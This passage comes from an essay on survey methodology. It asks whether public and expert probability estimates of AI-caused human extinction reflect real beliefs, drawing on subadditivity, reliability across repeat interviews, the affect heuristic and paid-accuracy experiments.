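Here *n* is the number of categories, *b* is what the person believes and *w* is the weight left on the starting point. Suppose someone believes that extinction by 2100 has a 1% chance. "Will humanity die out by 2100?" has two possible answers, so if even a tenth of the weight stays on 1/2, she will answer about 6%, six times what she believes. The same weight would barely change her answer for an event she thought 40% likely.

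Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, though it also affected leading experts in decision analysis. Its size could therefore be a rough measure of how much knowledge an answer reflects. When a researcher redraws the categories, people who are guessing about extinction risk should change their answers much more than people with well-informed estimates.

### A test for AI extinction

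A researcher could apply all this to AI by dividing extinction from AI into three parts. People might deliberately use AI to kill everyone, AI systems might escape human control and do so, or AI might set off a war that nobody survives. The instructions would tell respondents to count only the main cause, so that the parts could not overlap. A separate group would answer each question. The numbers in this table are invented:

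| Question | Hypothetical mean answer |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 14% |
| ... through deliberate misuse | 7.7% |
| ... through loss of control | 8.6% |
| ... through war | 7.7% |
| Sum of the three parts | 24% |

These answers would be incoherent, because the parts exceed the whole by ten points.

The comparison has to use means, because medians can look subadditive even when everyone is coherent, and means cannot. For example, three people might judge only misuse and war. The first gives misuse 2% and war 0%, the second gives misuse 0% and war 2%, and the third gives each 2%. If these are the only ways AI could cause extinction, coherent totals are 2%, 2% and 4%. The median for each part is 2%, so the medians of the parts add up to 4%, but the median total is only 2%.

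No published study appears to have run such a test on the public's estimates of extinction, from AI or anything else. But Grace and colleagues found something similar among AI researchers. They asked a third group, of 661, how likely *human inability to control* advanced AI was to cause extinction or disempowerment. This inability is one way AI advances could cause those outcomes, so it should not get a higher probability than AI advances in general. However, the group's answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the broader question. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between the means in groups of this size, and the 2022 edition of the survey had the same medians and a slightly larger gap in means.

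Grace and colleagues described the answers as mostly consistent, and the difference is small compared with the disagreement among the researchers. But it is in the direction that support theory predicts. "Future AI advances" leaves the reader to think of how a catastrophe might happen, while "inability to control" suggests a way. The wording may also have changed the meaning, since losing control of advanced AI is close to what many people would call disempowerment.

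In the same survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, then asked them to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category is broader than extinction, but its mean was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Mostly the same people answered both kinds of question. Fox and Clemen's account would explain the gap, since people start from one half when asked for a single probability and from a lower number when given a list of outcomes. But some respondents may have expected extinction from weaker AI systems, or may not have thought of disempowerment as extremely bad.

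### Dates and probabilities

Probabilities and dates should fit together too, though the AI researchers' answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* did not. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* describes a test of this in May 2024 with 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. They forecast when an AI system would first have subjective experience, which includes perceiving and feeling. Some gave a probability for each of three dates and others gave a date for each of three probabilities. The medians were:

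| Question | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one exists now (2024) | 5% | 1% |
| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance is 90% | 2075 | 2100 |

The survey team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and found no significant difference between the two formats (*p* = .882). The medians fit together fairly well for the next few decades. For example, members of the public who saw dates gave a 30% chance by 2034, which falls between the 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2050 given by those who saw probabilities. The later medians conflict, because the first group gave a 60% chance by 2100 while the second put the 90% point at 2075.

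Much of the conflict may come from the questionnaire, which did not let people who were naming dates answer "never". In a separate question, half the public gave at least a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. People who believe this cannot coherently name a year by which the chance of AI having it reaches 90%, but these respondents had to enter one.

Answers in the two formats differed much more in Grace and colleagues' survey, which asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Answers from those who gave dates implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers from those who gave probabilities implied a 50% chance within 34. Respondents also put the 50% point for automating every *occupation* at 2116, nearly 70 years later than for every *task* (2047). This is odd, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.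 Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon.

AI researchers have presumably thought more about what machines will be able to do than about what machines will feel, yet their answers about capabilities are less consistent across question formats. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence that people had an estimate before they were asked.

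### Coherent beliefs with random errors

People could break the rules even if their underlying beliefs obeyed them. In Costello and Watts's *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a person judges how likely an event is by going through a set of memories and counting those in which it happened. Each time, there is a small chance *d* that she misreads the memory, counting an event that did not happen or missing one that did. If the true share of memories is *P*, her average answer will be

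$$P(1 - d) + (1 - P)d = P + d - 2dP$$

Errors push low probabilities up, because there are more memories to count by mistake than to miss. If she judges *n* exclusive parts of an event separately, she adds this upward push *n* times. If she judges the whole event, she adds it once. When the parts make up the whole, the terms in *P* cancel and her answers for the parts exceed her answer for the whole by an average of

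$$(n - 1)d$$

For an event and its complement, the errors cancel completely and the average answers sum to one. This matches the medical students' 99%.

The invented answers about AI extinction fit this model. A person's beliefs are coherent if she puts the chance of extinction at 3% from misuse, 4% from loss of control, 3% from war and 10% in total. If *d* is 5%, her average answers will be 7.7%, 8.6% and 7.7% for the parts and 14% for the whole, as in the table. Smaller errors also matter when the believed risk is small. With *d* at 1%, someone who believes that the total risk is 1% would answer, on average, about 2% for the whole and about 4% for the three parts together.

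Costello and Watts tested their model with combinations of answers in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, probability theory requires that

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

In two experiments, people's answers combined this way averaged very close to zero, even though the separate answers were biased. Costello and Watts argue that people relying on crude shortcuts would have no reason to make errors that cancel out so closely. Researchers could try the same test with, say, an AI disaster and a nuclear war that each kill a billion people. If respondents were only expressing dread, they might give "both" a high number because it sounds worst, and the sum would then tend to fall below zero.

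Random error probably does not explain everything. In the simplest version of the model, no average answer can be lower than *d*. To produce the Tel Aviv physicians' total of 164%, *d* would have to be 32%, but their average for death in hospital was only 14%. The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that naming an outcome did make it seem more likely. The model is also harder to apply to extinction, since nobody has memories of it to count. Costello and Watts say the noise could come from other sources, and inattention seems a likely one in online surveys. Other experiments have found more subadditivity when people make judgments with divided attention.

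### What incoherence can show

A respondent whose numbers don't fit together may still have beliefs about extinction. The Tel Aviv physicians surely had beliefs about heart attacks, even though their probabilities summed to far more than 100%. But incoherence limits how precisely we can interpret an answer. If people give 14% to a whole and a total of 24% to its parts, at least one of those figures must be at least five points from what they believe. Someone who answers 60% would still think extinction fairly likely if that answer were off by five points, but an error of that size could be larger than the probability believed by someone who answers 2%.

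Coherent answers do not prove that a respondent holds a belief. Anyone who knows that the risk can't shrink over a longer period can answer 1%, 5% and 20% for extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. A respondent who answers 80% for extinction to send a message about AI companies can easily answer 20% for survival, so checking that the two sum to 100% will not reveal her motive. Answers can also be consistent with each other when their overall level is wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, college graduates' median probability was lower for extinction caused by AI than for extinction from all causes in both question formats, although their medians in the two formats differed by a factor of more than half a million.

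Coherence tests are most informative about belief when respondents cannot see what the researcher is comparing. Suppose one group is asked for the probability of human extinction within 50 years, and a separate group is asked about 500 years. Similar first answers from the two groups would be evidence against the idea that most people are estimating a risk that builds up over time, though people can also neglect time when making sincere estimates.

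Researchers also cannot tell from incoherent numbers in a single interview whether someone has a belief and reports it with random errors, or has no belief and answers at random. To find out, they have to ask the same person the same question again. Someone with a belief should give answers that scatter around one value and differ consistently from the answers of people who believe something else.

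## Repeat interviews and unsettled opinions

Since the 1940s, political scientists have asked the same people the same question twice, mostly about candidates and policies. Many people change their answers, and researchers still disagree about why.

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, started the main dispute in 1964. He used interviews with the same US adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960 about issues such as foreign aid, school desegregation and public housing. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. On the least stable question, whether government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, the correlation between people's answers in 1956 and 1958 was only 0.24.

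Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well. He proposed that some people have fixed views and everyone else has "nonattitudes" and answers at random. Under this model, 13 matching answers in 20 could come from six people with fixed views and 14 who flip coins, seven of whom match by luck.

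Converse tested the model on the question about private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 belonged to the random group, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Their correlation was 0.004. For those who had not switched, the model predicted a correlation of 0.47, and the actual correlation was 0.49. The model fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

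### Unreliable questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed the main earlier study and blamed nearly all the inconsistency on vague questions. In models of this kind, everyone has a real opinion *T*, and the answer at interview *t* is

$$X_t = T + e_t$$

where the error *e* is new each time. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error:

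$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

If opinions never change, the correlation between any two interviews equals ρ, whether they are two years apart or four. Converse found this same pattern, but here it arises even though everyone has an opinion.

The model also explains the answers of people who switched sides. If errors are independent, someone who went from "for" to "against" is no more likely to lean against than someone who went the other way. Their second answers therefore don't help to predict their third, and the correlation between the two should be zero in this model too.

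Random error weakens the correlation between any two measures. To estimate what it would be without error, researchers use the *correction for attenuation*, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}}$$

For example, if stated probabilities of extinction had a reliability of 0.4, support for AI regulation had a reliability of 0.8, and the two correlated at 0.20, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation to 0.35.

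Applied to repeat interviews, the correction can mislead. Suppose three interviews all correlate with one another at 0.40. If the errors are independent and any real change is gradual, the reliability is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12} \, r_{23}}{r_{13}} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.40}{0.40} = 0.40$$

and the corrected correlation between interviews is 0.40/0.40, or exactly 1. It looks as if everyone had an opinion and kept it. But if 40% of people had fixed views and 60% flipped coins, all three correlations would also be 0.40. The correction would still give 1, although most of the sample had no opinion.

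Researchers have therefore looked at who gives unstable answers. If the questions cause the instability, well-informed people should have nearly as much trouble with them as anyone else. Achen found only slight differences between groups. But Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, argue that earlier researchers had measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Freeder and colleagues instead measured whether people knew which candidate stood further to the left on each issue. Using interviews with 475 Americans in 1972 and 1976, they averaged answers to four economic questions to reduce random error. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, compared with 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none. They conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that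 only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

People who know where the parties stand may give stable answers partly because they adopt their own party's position. Liberals and conservatives are now moving apart on AI, so answers about extinction could become more stable for the same reason, without anyone learning more about the risk.

### Answers that depend on what comes to mind

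In the third account, from Zaller and Feldman, people answer a survey question by averaging whatever reasons come to mind, and reasons they have thought about recently are more likely to do so. Zaller and Feldman reject both the view that answers are random and the view that they report fixed opinions.

In a 1987 survey, people explained what they were thinking about when they answered. A teacher interviewed in May strongly favored more government spending, saying the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and did not mention schools. When interviewers asked people to consider both sides before answering, about 75% expressed some ambivalence on each of three issues.

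Someone might have four thoughts about AI. Two make extinction seem impossible, one suggests a 20% chance and one suggests 60%. If all four come to mind in every interview, she averages them and answers 20% each time. If only one comes to mind each time, at random, she answers 0%, 20% or 60%, but her answers still average 20% over many interviews. A researcher might take that average for a belief she had always held and reported with error, even though she might never have put the four thoughts together until someone asked.

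Changed answers are also common on questions that people can answer sensibly. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated a two-choice question a few questions later in the same survey. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer, though they had learned nothing relevant in between. Random answering would produce 50%. Jenke and King also rewrote four questions from a national election survey to remove known faults, and none of the changes had a significant effect on stability. They argue that much of the instability comes from randomness in human choice, even among people with real preferences.

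Most of these surveys asked people to choose between two options that differed in many ways, so the 23% may not apply to questions that ask for a single percentage. But it is a reason not to dismiss someone who says 10% today and 15% tomorrow, since people are inconsistent on familiar subjects too.

### Asking for a probability twice

To estimate the reliability of lay extinction probabilities, researchers would need to ask the same people for a probability on two occasions, without trying to persuade them in between, and report the correlation between their answers. Reports of this correlation are hard to find.

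The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a close substitute. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked people how much AI would affect society by 2040. Respondents divided their probability among levels on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The public's mean forecast barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

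These means could hide individual changes that cancel out. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. That margin is wide, since one point on the scale separates credit cards from electricity. The Institute did not report a correlation between the two sets of forecasts.

The percentage format may make answers more reliable. Alwin and Krosnick's *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions and found that those with more answer options tended to be more reliable. A percentage scale has far more options than the usual scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". But respondents use few of them for extinction, with many answering 0% or 1%. Even reliable answers might not be estimates, since people can also report feelings reliably.

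Low reliability would matter most for the highest answers. Take Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, with its mean of 26%. If the reliability were 0.4, people who answered 80% would on average answer about

$$26 + 0.4 \times (80 - 26) \approx 48\%$$

in a second interview, even if nothing had changed their views. (This assumes a straight-line relationship between the two answers.) Some of the people who give very high numbers in a single survey would therefore be people whose answers happened to be high that day. The 0.4 is only an illustration, but a real figure would show how seriously to take the upper tail.

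### Who had thought of AI beforehand

Researchers can also check whether people had connected AI with extinction before a survey suggested it. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans for the three likeliest causes of extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI has risen steadily:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
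| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The respondents came from Prolific, and the Observatory warns that some did not take the questions seriously. It says the 34% figure is not very meaningful by itself, but it is more confident about the upward trend.

The April 2023 figure can be compared with Rethink Priorities' survey two months later, in which half of US adults put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% or more. If only 12% of adults would have named AI among the three most likely causes, then at least 38% gave it a chance of 15% or more but would not have named it. To be consistent, they would have to think at least three other causes were each at least as likely as AI, which would bring their total for extinction to at least 60%. But only 24% of Randle and Eckersley's respondents, and 13% of the American crowd workers in the 2018 survey, put the chance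 of extinction from all causes in the next century at 50% or more.

So a sizeable minority of those who gave AI 15% or more in 2023 probably had no such estimate before they saw the question. The inference is rough because the samples and time periods differed, and the Center for AI Safety's statement came out between the April and June surveys. Some people may also have had AI in mind but not listed it.

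Rethink Priorities raised that possibility in its 2024 survey of British adults. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov offered a list of causes in 2023, 17% chose AI, even though people picked fewer causes from the list than they wrote down for Rethink Priorities. The share for climate change was lower with YouGov's list, at 38%. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may have already thought of it but worried that it would sound silly.

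In a comment on its December 2025 results, the Existential Risk Observatory said that when it also asked for probabilities, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk at all. This suggests that they constructed an answer when asked or had no real opinion (a "nonattitude"). Still, the probabilities usually showed similar trends to the measure of whether people saw AI as an extinction risk, so they were probably not pure noise.

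### When people change their answers after an argument

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory asked 500 people in the US and the Netherlands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The respondents then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. Their mean answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no comparison group that saw unrelated material, so it can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of being asked twice by people with an obvious interest in the subject.

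*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar study at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human data might understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

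About 180 people had chosen to attend, and 89 of them completed anonymous surveys both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%". The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same range both times.

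The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised answer | Lowered answer | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The experts' result depends on two people who lowered their answers.

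Random inconsistency can't explain most of the changes. Overall, 29 people raised their answers and six lowered them. If chance raises answers as often as it lowers them, it accounts for about six of the 29 increases.

Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as belief updating. People who had never heard the arguments had more to learn, so they should have changed their answers more. Someone who goes from 50% to 70% should have heard evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely if AI will lead to catastrophe as if it will not. Soares's opinion alone could hardly have been such strong evidence, since the audience already knew it from the title of his book. But his reasons, or his answers to objections, could have been new to them.

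A weakly held view would produce the same pattern. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a newcomer might answer 40% by averaging two thoughts about AI. If the talk adds a third that suggests 100%, her answer rises to 60%. Someone who averaged ten thoughts to reach 40% would rise only to about 45%. Both might move toward the speaker without considering how strong his evidence was.

Kestin and Soares also point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident in them. They take this as further support for the view that people updated their beliefs, but an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not his evidence was good.

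Some attendees may have wanted to please the organizers. They answered right after the talk, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have pushed estimates up even though the answers were anonymous. If social pressure alone explained the increase, people who knew the subject well should have raised their answers about as much as newcomers did, unless their firmer views made them less willing to go along. The familiarity ratings may also be somewhat unreliable, because attendees gave them only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might have decided that she had known only "a little" before.

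The experts' steadiness is also ambiguous. Like the participants in the 2022 tournament, they may have already considered most of the arguments, or they may have been stubborn.

A follow-up survey by an unrelated organization a few months later would help distinguish these explanations. People who had raised their numbers to please the organizers would no longer have a reason to do so. Those who had answered based on what was on their minds would tend to return to their earlier answers as the talk faded from memory, while those convinced by the arguments should mostly keep their new ones. The Observatory did not measure how long the effect of its articles and videos lasted, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

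Researchers could also have participants hear two talks, one by Soares and one by a skeptic, in random order. The order should make little difference to people who weigh the evidence, because everyone has heard the same arguments by the end. If participants' final answers mostly follow the last speaker's view, they are probably answering from what they heard most recently.

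## Experiments on feelings and judged risk

A question about AI and extinction may first bring a feeling to mind. Psychologists have studied how people turn such feelings into sincere estimates, mostly for technologies much older than today's AI.

### Answering an easier question

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Kahneman (2018) described what he and the psychologist Shane Frederick called *attribute substitution*. A person who has to judge one thing instead judges something related that comes to mind more easily, and gives the result as her answer. Someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily she can think of quick breakups. Similarly, someone asked how likely AI is to cause extinction may go by how bad AI feels to her.

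Kahneman's clearest example is an experiment about Tom W., a fictional graduate student who was orderly, uncreative and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how common each field was. The first group thought Tom was more like students in the smaller fields, so the correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −0.65. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They knew the description came from dubious personality tests, so they should have relied mostly on the size of the fields. But their ranking almost exactly matched the first group's, with a correlation of 0.97.

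Kahneman argued that when people answer a different question from the one they were asked, they understand the original question and don't notice the substitution. If they do notice, they adjust their answer or abandon it. A respondent who turned her dislike of AI into an answer of 15% would therefore sincerely say that she had estimated a probability.

An earlier question can produce the feeling that influences a later answer. In one survey, students said how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they'd had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Asking people whether they trust AI companies just before asking about extinction could affect their answers about extinction in the same way.

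### Judging risks by liking

Kahneman thought the most important recent development in this research was the affect heuristic, proposed by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as a sense of something's "goodness" or "badness", which people sometimes feel without being aware of it. People who use the heuristic consult this feeling when they judge how risky or beneficial something is.

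The idea helps to explain why people tend to see riskier technologies as less beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found this pattern in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, and it was linked to people's overall opinion of each technology. The pattern is puzzling because actual risks and benefits should tend to rise together. Very useful technologies can be safe or dangerous, but useless ones are rarely very dangerous, because society would ban them.

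People could produce this pattern without using their feelings if, when asked about risk, they subtracted the benefits and reported what was left. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). They had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities. Some students had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for subtraction, and the rest had as long as they wanted. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings of the same item was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

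Haste usually makes answers more random, which should weaken correlations. The stronger correlation suggests that the hurried students based both ratings on something simple. It may have been a feeling, but a quick thought such as "the government regulates this" could have had the same effect. The experiment was also small. When Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation within each student's ratings, leaving out the two most extreme items, the difference between the averages (−0.45 and −0.33) was only borderline significant.

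In their second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated it again. Each student's texts described only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had read nothing about benefits.

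Many students didn't respond this way. The texts changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and the UK. The table shows how the rating that the text did not cover changed, in points on the ten-point scale:

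| What people read | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Lower benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Higher benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Lower risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Higher risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions were correct. But people who read that a technology had few benefits did not judge it riskier, perhaps because information about benefits arouses weaker feelings, or because people know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous.

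Efendic and colleagues caution that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings caused the changes. Many people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", which would link the two ratings through the meanings of the words. "The percent chance that AI will cause human extinction" is harder to read as simply meaning "bad", so feelings about AI may affect stated probabilities less than ratings of risk.

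### One attitude toward AI or several

If people judge everything about AI by a single feeling, those who expect it to destroy jobs should also tend to expect it to escape control and threaten humanity. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and measured their views of five AI risks, including these three. The answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83. This statistic, α, measures how closely the items on a scale agree. If the items vary about equally,

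$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{r}}$$

where *k* is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between two of them. With five items, an alpha of 0.83 implies an average correlation of about 0.49. That is high for single survey questions, but it means that two items typically share only about a quarter of their variation.

People's answers to different questions agree even more when the questions ask how good or bad something will be. In a US survey described in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), people rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from definitely negative to definitely positive. The alpha was 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.70. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which lonelier and more neurotic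 people had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact. Loneliness is not evidence about what AI will do, so some of these differences probably come from how people feel in general.

Other results don't fit a single like-or-dislike attitude. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI separately, because the same person can see a lot of both. In Germany, average agreement was 4.91 out of 7 for the risks and 4.25 for the benefits, both above the midpoint of 4. Across the nine countries, people who saw more benefits were more supportive of military AI, but so were people who saw more risks. If those who saw more risks simply disliked AI, they should have been less supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them see military AI as a strategic necessity.

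Some people may also agree with most statements they read. They would score high on both risks and benefits, which could hide an inverse relation between the two. They would also make answers about different risks more alike than people's views of those risks.

People also distinguish between uses of AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a German survey about 71 tasks that AI might do. The perceived balance of risks and benefits depended on the task, and respondents thought having AI decide legal cases was very risky and not very useful. A general feeling about AI can't explain why the same people judge some tasks so differently from others.

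These surveys did not ask for the percent chance of extinction. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could fully agree. Some researchers treat such statements as measures of attitude. The questionnaire in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) lists "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind" under attitudes, next to "I trust artificial intelligence".

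A better test would be to ask the same people for the chances of extinction from AI, extinction from nuclear war and mass unemployment from AI. If their answers about AI extinction correlated most strongly with their answers about unemployment, a shared attitude toward AI would be a likely cause. A stronger correlation with their answers about nuclear war would more likely come from general pessimism or a habit of giving high percentages. Estimates for AI and nuclear weapons were correlated in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but its participants were not ordinary members of the public.

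No published experiment seems to have changed how much people like AI and then asked them for the probability of a catastrophe. The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a similar design. Participants answered questions about losing control to AI and about AI replacing workers, before and after reading material that described AI in either more human or less human terms. But this difference in wording may not affect how much people like AI.

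AI would be a better subject than natural gas for an experiment on how liking a technology affects its judged risk. Suppose people read that AI will soon cure several cancers. Those who judge by their feelings should like AI more and give a lower probability of extinction. Those who think about what AI can do might give a higher one, since a system that can cure cancer might also be able to design a deadly virus.

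### Good reasons for an inverse relation

People can also link low risk with high benefit for good reasons. Someone who trusts a technology's makers may expect them both to build something useful and to prevent accidents. Suppose she thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and gives these probabilities:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefits | 80% | 40% |
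| Disaster | 2% | 10% |

At first, she should put the chance of disaster at 6%. If she learns that the technology has brought large benefits, she should then think the company is twice as likely to be careful as careless, and lower the chance of disaster to about 4.7%. This assumes that benefits and disasters are otherwise unrelated. She has lowered her estimate of the risk using only information about benefits, without relying on her feelings.

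Trust explains the survey results better than the experimental results. The Oregon students who read about the benefits of nuclear power learned that it doesn't depend on imported oil and could meet growing demand, but these facts are not much evidence of how careful the operators are. However, the students also read that nuclear power already produced a substantial share of US electricity, and they could reasonably have inferred that such a widely used technology was fairly safe.

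Trust may matter more for AI, because few people can inspect the systems themselves. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses trust in AI companies and perceived risk, measured in a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the US, to predict support for regulation. Surveys like this could show whether, among people who trust the companies equally, those who see less risk still see more benefit. But people may trust a company because they like its products, so adjusting for trust could also remove part of the effect of feelings.

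### Beliefs that begin as feelings

A probability judgment can be a belief even if a feeling caused it. Someone frightened by a rough flight might conclude that plane crashes are common. Her conclusion is a belief if it guides her choices and expectations and responds to evidence, for example if she drives instead, expects to read about more crashes, and changes her mind after seeing the accident statistics.

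Feelings can also improve judgment. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes research on people with neurological damage that blocks emotional reactions but leaves most of their reasoning intact. These people make much worse decisions about risks.

Loewenstein and colleagues mainly argue, however, that feelings about a risk can diverge from estimates of it, and that feelings often drive behavior when this happens. Many people with phobias know they have little to fear but still can't face the situation. Others dread plane crashes, which they consider very unlikely, yet hardly worry about car accidents. Private behavior could therefore mislead researchers who use it to test for belief. Someone might refuse to use AI products because they make her uneasy, even though she thinks the chance of extinction is tiny.

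Conversely, Rethink Priorities' June 2023 results imply that at least 18% of US adults saw at least a 15% chance of human extinction from AI but worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. Their answers can't simply have expressed daily worry, though they could still have expressed a dislike of AI that rarely bothers them.

Researchers could separate the effects of feelings and evidence by changing one at a time. One group could read about an AI catastrophe in which everyone dies painlessly, and another about the same catastrophe with prolonged suffering. The suffering makes the outcome worse but no more likely, so a higher average probability in the second group would suggest that feelings affect the answers. A third group could read the painless version along with news that AI companies had found a reliable way to prevent such a catastrophe. If that group gave a lower probability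 than the first, people would also be responding to evidence about how likely extinction is.

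## Experiments that pay partisans for accurate answers

A respondent who mistakes her dread of AI for an estimate is still answering sincerely, unlike one who exaggerates her estimate to get AI companies regulated. Political scientists have looked for insincere answers since 2004, mostly by asking American Democrats and Republicans about the economy.

Republicans and Democrats often disagree about plain facts. US unemployment was 7.1% in 1980 and 5.5% in 1988, near the end of Republican Ronald Reagan's presidency. In 1988 more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed what they said, or they may not have wanted to give Reagan credit.

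To test whether partisans' survey answers express beliefs or party loyalty, researchers ask factual questions that divide the parties and offer a randomly chosen group money for correct answers. If the gap between the parties is smaller in the paid group, researchers usually infer that some of the unpaid respondents were showing support for their party rather than reporting what they believed.

### Paying for facts

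*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) reports two such experiments. On questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans differed, paying for correct answers shrank the gap by about 55% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Another group in the second experiment could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know, and their gap was about 80% smaller than the unpaid group's.

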